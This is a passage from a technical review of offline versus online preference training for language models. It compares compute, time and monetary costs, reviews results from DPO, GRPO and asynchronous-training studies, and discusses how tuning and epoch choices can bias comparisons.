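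The result for shuffled answers is compatible with the best-of-two runs in 2024, where shuffled imitation kept up with online training, because the two studies imitated different responses. The 2024 runs used only the preferred response of each pair, so even the early pairs supplied the better of two attempts. Sheng and colleagues imitated every response, and a shuffled mixture of these teaches the model to answer like an average of its weaker and stronger versions.

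In several cases, data from early in online training was unnecessary. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model repeatedly to imitate only the last batch brought it within 1 percentage point of the online result on three benchmarks. A smaller model, SmolLM2, needed the last 50 batches to come as close. Tang and colleagues had found that pairs from the final online model were nearly useless for offline IPO, so the choice of loss again seems decisive. Imitation makes strong responses more likely even if the model seldom writes them, whereas a preference loss teaches only the difference between two responses. Saved answers could also train other models. A 0.6-billion-parameter model that imitated the larger model's saved answers did about as well on MATH-500 as one trained on new answers from the larger model after its training had finished.

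Early responses are not always harmful late in training. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), from Tencent, studied on-policy distillation, the teacher-and-student method that Fu and colleagues used. A 0.6-billion-parameter student trained for 40 updates on its current responses, then for 20 more on either new responses or ones it had written before training. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, the student averaged 29.4% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks after training on the old responses and 26.5% after training on the new ones. The old responses worked less well when used before the new ones than after them.

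The teacher's feedback probably explains the difference. It shows the student what to write next at every point, so the student can learn even from a weak old response. By update 40, 99% of the sampled passages from old responses had become less likely under the student, but its predictions on those passages still differed from the teacher's. The label on an old preference pair, by contrast, shows only which of two early attempts was better. No published replay test has varied the order of saved preference pairs on a recent large model, so it is unclear how much the 2024 result depends on small models and the IPO loss.

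## Equal computation and equal tuning

Generating and judging new responses takes computation, so an online run needs more of it per pair than an offline run on stored data. The size of the difference depends on the measure. Experimenters can match runs on the number of parameter updates at the same batch size, or on total arithmetic operations, including those used to generate and score text. They can also match hours on the same machines, or total spending, including labels and outside services. Runs that match on one measure can differ severalfold on another, because processors sometimes sit idle and some operations run much faster than others.

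### A rough cost per pair

In a forward pass, a model processes text and computes the probability of each token. This takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because computing how to change the parameters takes about 4 more.

Suppose the current model, the reference model and the judge each have $P$ parameters, and every response has $L$ tokens. A DPO update on one pair trains the current model on $2L$ tokens, which takes $12PL$ operations. The reference model also reads both responses, which takes another $4PL$, for a total of $16PL$. An online run first generates $k$ responses and has the judge read them, at $2PL$ each for writing and judging, so it adds $4kPL$. The ratio of the two costs is

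$$\frac{\text{online}}{\text{offline}} = \frac{16PL + 4kPL}{16PL} = 1 + \frac{k}{4}.$$

Online training therefore takes 1.5 times as much computation as offline training when the model generates two responses per prompt, and five times as much when it generates 16. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 200-token responses, offline training takes about 26 trillion operations per pair, while online training takes about 38 trillion with two responses per prompt and 128 trillion with 16.

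With equal computation, the offline run can make more updates. Three online epochs use as much computation as 4.5 offline epochs at $k = 2$ and 15 at $k = 16$. The extra epochs may help little, since offline DPO can get worse when it trains on the same pairs many times.

### What the formula leaves out

The assumption of equal sizes matters most for the judge. If the judge has ten times as many parameters as the current model, an online run with two responses per prompt uses 3.75 times as much computation as an offline run, instead of 1.5 times.

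An offline run can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Over many epochs, its compute per pair then falls from $16PL$ to nearly $12PL$, while the online run has to calculate these probabilities for every new pair. This raises the ratio of online to offline compute to about 2 at $k = 2$ and 6.7 at $k = 16$.

Counting the cost of collecting the offline data has the opposite effect. If the starting model wrote $k$ candidates for each stored pair and the same judge scored them, that work also cost $4kPL$ per distinct pair. Spread over $E$ epochs, the offline cost per presentation becomes

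$$16PL + \frac{4kPL}{E}.$$

With 16 candidates and three epochs, this is about $37PL$, so online training takes 2.1 times as much computation instead of five times. If the offline run stores a different pair for every epoch, as in arm B of the four-run design, the two methods need the same amount of computation. The computation for generating offline data can be left out only if someone else has already generated the data.

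Prompts add tokens to every stage. If each stage processes the prompt once per response, a long prompt increases the computation for offline and online training in the same proportion. Generation software can often process the prompt once and use the result for all $k$ responses, so online training needs relatively less computation when prompts are long.

The largest omission is speed. A model can read all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it has to generate them one at a time, which often leaves much of a processor's capacity unused. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two programs for generating 1,024 responses on graphics processing units (GPUs). A standard training library took about 60 seconds on four GPUs, while vLLM, a library designed for generation, took about 11.5 seconds on one. The training library therefore used about 21 times as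 much GPU time for roughly the same arithmetic.

### From offline to online in steps

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much performance depends on the refresh interval, counted here in updates. The first table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of math problems.

| Method | Refresh interval | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
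| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The second table covers instruction following, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjust for response length.

| Method | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
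|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as the judge, offline DPO scored 38.3 and online DPO scored 60.1. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, they scored 39.4 and 62.8. Online DPO led by more than 20 points in both cases.

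The longest refresh interval in each table already gave most of the improvement over offline DPO. One exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where refreshing every 10 updates scored 43.0, well short of the 50.4 for fully online training. An interval of 100 updates, or about three epochs, was too unstable for instruction following, at least with the settings chosen for that task.

A longer interval reduces waiting time but not computation if the model still writes new responses each time it visits a prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, but they don't report running times, so the number of hours saved is unknown.

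They also point out that DPO trains on only two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group. By the same rule of thumb, GRPO with eight responses takes $96PL$ operations per prompt, including a judge and a reference model of size $P$. Online DPO that picks its pair from eight responses takes $48PL$. The two methods score similarly, which suggests that online DPO can be the more compute-efficient one.

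### Results by elapsed time

In ordinary synchronous training, generation and updates take turns, so if they run on separate GPUs, one group is always idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues use asynchronous training, which runs both at once. While the model trains on one batch of responses, a copy from the previous update generates the next batch, so the responses are one update out of date.

They tested this on a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, using eight GPUs, and on Rho-1B, a small model they trained on GSM8K's school math problems, using four GPUs. For the chatbot, they report win rates against human-written responses, as judged by GPT-4o.

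| Task and method | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO | 57.2% | 57.2% | 230 minutes | 142 minutes |
| Chatbot, PPO | 53.0% | 52.6% | 507 minutes | 446 minutes |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 minutes | 129 minutes |

The paper calls the first asynchronous run 38% faster and the last 68% faster, but it calculates these figures differently. Based on the reported minutes, training time fell by 38% and 41%. A second table gives 213 and 154 minutes for the same two chatbot runs with online DPO, which would be a reduction of only 28%.

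The experiment didn't include offline DPO, but its timings can be used to estimate how long an offline run would take. In the synchronous chatbot run, each step took 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training. An offline run with the same 233 steps would need only the training time, about 128 minutes. By this estimate, synchronous online training takes 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as offline training, and asynchronous training takes 1.1 to 1.2 times as long. So when generation overlaps with training, online and offline runs of equal length make fairly similar numbers of updates, not counting any time spent collecting the offline data.

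Overlapping generation and training adds overhead. In the GSM8K run, training took 12.8 seconds per step and generation 12.2, so a perfect overlap would have taken about 13 seconds. Each step actually took 15.1 seconds because the two processes competed for time on the computer and had to exchange responses and updated parameters.

Faster software also contributed to the shorter times in some of Noukhovitch and colleagues' other tests. For summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training was 25% faster, but it generated responses with vLLM, while the synchronous run used the slower training library. The researchers acknowledge that existing synchronous systems are probably better optimised than theirs.

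How old the responses can be before training suffers depends on the loss and the model. In the summarisation experiments, the model generated between one and 64 batches at a time and then trained on them in turn. PPO's win rate fell as the number of batches rose, though two batches worked about as well as one. Online DPO was the only loss that still worked reasonably well with 64 batches, and old responses harmed larger language models less. This fits the results of Lanchantin and colleagues for long refresh intervals.

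Online training can also use idle processors to generate extra responses. When training took twice as long as generation, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the model write four responses per prompt instead of two, then trained on the best and worst. This roughly doubled the difference in reward within each pair. The model reached the same win rate in half as many updates, which made the run 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. By the compute formula, a pair chosen from four responses takes a third more arithmetic than one chosen from two, but with half as many updates, the total falls by a third.

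When generation is the slower stage, the idle training GPUs can make more updates on the same batch. For the two smaller models, two or three updates per batch gave a higher win rate for the same number of generated responses. Both ways of using idle GPUs moved the model further from its starting point for a given win rate, so a method that saves time can look worse when compared at equal KL.

### Making generation cheaper

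Later work has focused on reinforcement learning for reasoning, where responses are long and vary greatly in length. Lambert describes how one slow answer can hold up a whole batch. GRPO adds to the delay because it needs the group's average score. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an update therefore has to wait for every answer in the group.

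*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation and training within each round but still trains only on responses from the current model. Other systems train on older responses to run faster. Older responses can make training erratic, because methods that correct for a response's age may give a few responses very large weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes smaller steps when a few responses dominate a batch, and reports stable training with responses up to 128 updates old. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a loss designed for old responses and reports speed-ups of fourfold or more, with online DPO among its baselines.

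A faster method doesn't always lead to a better final model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared two asynchronous systems and found that they approached a similar performance limit, but one needed much less computation to get there. A comparison at a single small budget would have suggested that the faster system leads to a better final model. The same mistake is possible when comparing offline and online training, so a curve of performance against computation is more informative than one point.

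Generating fewer responses also saves computation. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method reusing earlier responses matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, apply this idea to online DPO by choosing prompts before the model answers them. Their method, DOTA, groups similar prompts and generates pairs for a small sample from each group. It then measures how much more probable the current model finds the rejected response than the preferred one:

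$$\text{score} = \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

In the next round, the method draws more prompts from groups with high scores, but it still returns to groups it has rarely sampled. Computing the score doesn't require running the reference model. DOTA resets the reference often enough that the weight in the DPO gradient stays near one half, so the reference has little effect on which pairs produce large updates. The last step of the argument is less certain, because a large log ratio doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

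On Llama-3-8B and two smaller Qwen models, DOTA got results comparable to training on every prompt with about a third of the computation. A saving of that size would more than offset the extra computation of online training at $k = 2$. But an offline developer can also choose which pairs to train on, so a fair comparison would allow selection in both runs.

### Equal money

Rented GPUs cost the same whether or not they are working. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the synchronous chatbot run in the table would cost about $92 and the asynchronous one $57. This difference would be small compared with the cost of human labels, since 1,000 labels at $1 each would cost more than ten times as much as either run.

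For research agents, fees for outside services can make up most of the cost of training. *OffSeeker* reports that, in a test of online training, 50 GRPO updates to an 8-billion-parameter model cost about $350 in search fees. Each update took 20 to 30 minutes, so all 50 took roughly 17 to 25 hours. The paper estimates search fees of more than $2,900 and $4,300 for two other agents that used online training.

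The paper lists the cost of its own offline training as zero. That figure appears to leave out data collection, in which agents searched the live web to produce 33,000 example attempts and the candidates for the preference pairs.

The benefit of online training also varied between agents. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, online training raised one 30-billion-parameter agent from 28.3 to 44.1, while a 9-billion-parameter agent fell from 15.7 to 15.1. Offline DPO raised OffSeeker from 24.2 to 26.6. These agents differed in training data and starting model, so the figures can't show which method gives more improvement per dollar.

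### A precedent from game-playing agents

A dispute about Atari games shows how much a comparison can depend on the amount of computation the baseline gets. In 2019, researchers introduced SimPLe, an agent that learned a model of each game and trained inside it. After about 100,000 interactions with a game, it did much better than Rainbow, which trains repeatedly on stored experience. This looked like evidence that learning a model of the game makes better use of limited data.

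van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, noticed that Rainbow's settings came from runs of 50 million interactions. With so much new experience, the agent had little need to study each piece of it closely, and it made one update for every four interactions. They had it update after every interaction instead. Over 100,000 interactions, it then trained on 3.2 million stored samples, still far fewer than the 15.2 million samples that SimPLe drew from its learned model.

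The modified Rainbow's median score over 26 games, with five training runs, matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% higher after 100,000. It did better in 17 of the games. The gain came from both extra computation and better tuning. Rainbow made more updates on the same experience, but van Hasselt and colleagues also started its training after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000 and had it look 20 steps ahead instead of three when estimating the value of an action.

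A similar test for preference training would give the offline run as many updates as possible with the same amount of computation as the online run, using settings chosen for a small dataset. The result might be different, because Rainbow kept collecting experience from its own play, while offline DPO doesn't train on responses the model generates as it learns.

### Tuning as a budget

Every trial run uses computation, so tuning counts toward a method's computation budget. Nine trial runs of offline DPO use as much computation as six online runs at $k = 2$, or fewer than two at $k = 16$. Because each online run uses more computation, an experimenter can't give the two methods both the same number of trials and the same total computation.

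Trying more settings raises the best score even if the settings make no difference. If the scores of repeated training runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of nine runs will be about 2.2 points above the average by luck alone. If the other method had only one run, this luck could hide a modest difference between the methods or create an apparent one. Repeating the chosen setting with new random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data, removes most of this advantage.

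Using identical settings for both methods doesn't make the tuning equal, because the best settings may differ. Within each task, Lanchantin and colleagues used the same learning rate and $\beta$ for offline, semi-online and online DPO, which may have suited one better than another. They also found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that raising epsilon, a constant in the formula for the size of each update, made this less common. A developer who didn't know about that setting might conclude that the method was unstable.

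Some methods also need less tuning. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that online DPO worked reasonably well on GSM8K with almost no tuning, unlike PPO and another reinforcement learning method. A comparison of carefully tuned models would not show this practical advantage.

Choosing which saved version of a model to evaluate, known as checkpoint selection, is another form of tuning. For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the version with the highest length-adjusted reward on 470 held-out prompts. This protects the offline run from a late decline, so overfitting in the final epochs probably doesn't explain the gap in their results. It can't make up for a lack of new pairs. They used the same reward model for training and selection, so the selection wasn't an independent check.

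Checkpoint selection takes little computation. Generating and judging one response to each of the 470 prompts takes about as much computation as training offline on 118 pairs, which is fewer than four batches of 32. But selection requires a judge that can score new responses, and an offline developer with only a set of human labels may not have one.

The number of training runs matters too. The mathematics results of Lanchantin and colleagues include errors calculated from 50 random seeds, but these seeds produced different answers from the same trained model, so the errors don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated. If separate training runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 2.8. Three runs of each method would reduce it to 1.6 but require three times the computation.

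### One epoch count for both methods

Many comparisons train both methods for the same number of epochs, but the number chosen can determine which method wins. The win rates in this invented example follow a common pattern. The offline model improves quickly and then overfits, while the online model improves for longer.

| Epochs | Offline win rate | Online win rate | Online lead |
|---|---|---|---|
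| 1 | 58% | 55% | −3 |
| 2 | 62% | 60% | −2 |
| 3 | 63% | 64% | +1 |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | +7 |
| 10 | 52% | 68% | +16 |

Stopping both runs after one epoch would make offline training look better, while stopping after 10 would show a large online advantage. Comparing the best version of each gives online training a 5-point lead. With $k = 2$, two online epochs use as much computation as three offline epochs, and the offline model is 3 points ahead at that budget. With a larger budget, the online model takes the lead because it keeps improving, while the offline developer can stop at 63% and leave the rest of the budget unused.

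The planned length of a run also affects the models saved before it ends. Many runs reduce the learning rate steadily until the last update, so a model saved at epoch 3 of a 10-epoch run has trained at a higher rate than a model from a 3-epoch run. Taking every result in the table from one long run could therefore understate what a shorter run would achieve. To compare the methods fairly at each budget, an experimenter would need to set the run length and learning rate separately for each method, choose the stopping point on held-out prompts, and evaluate the chosen models on different prompts with a separate judge.
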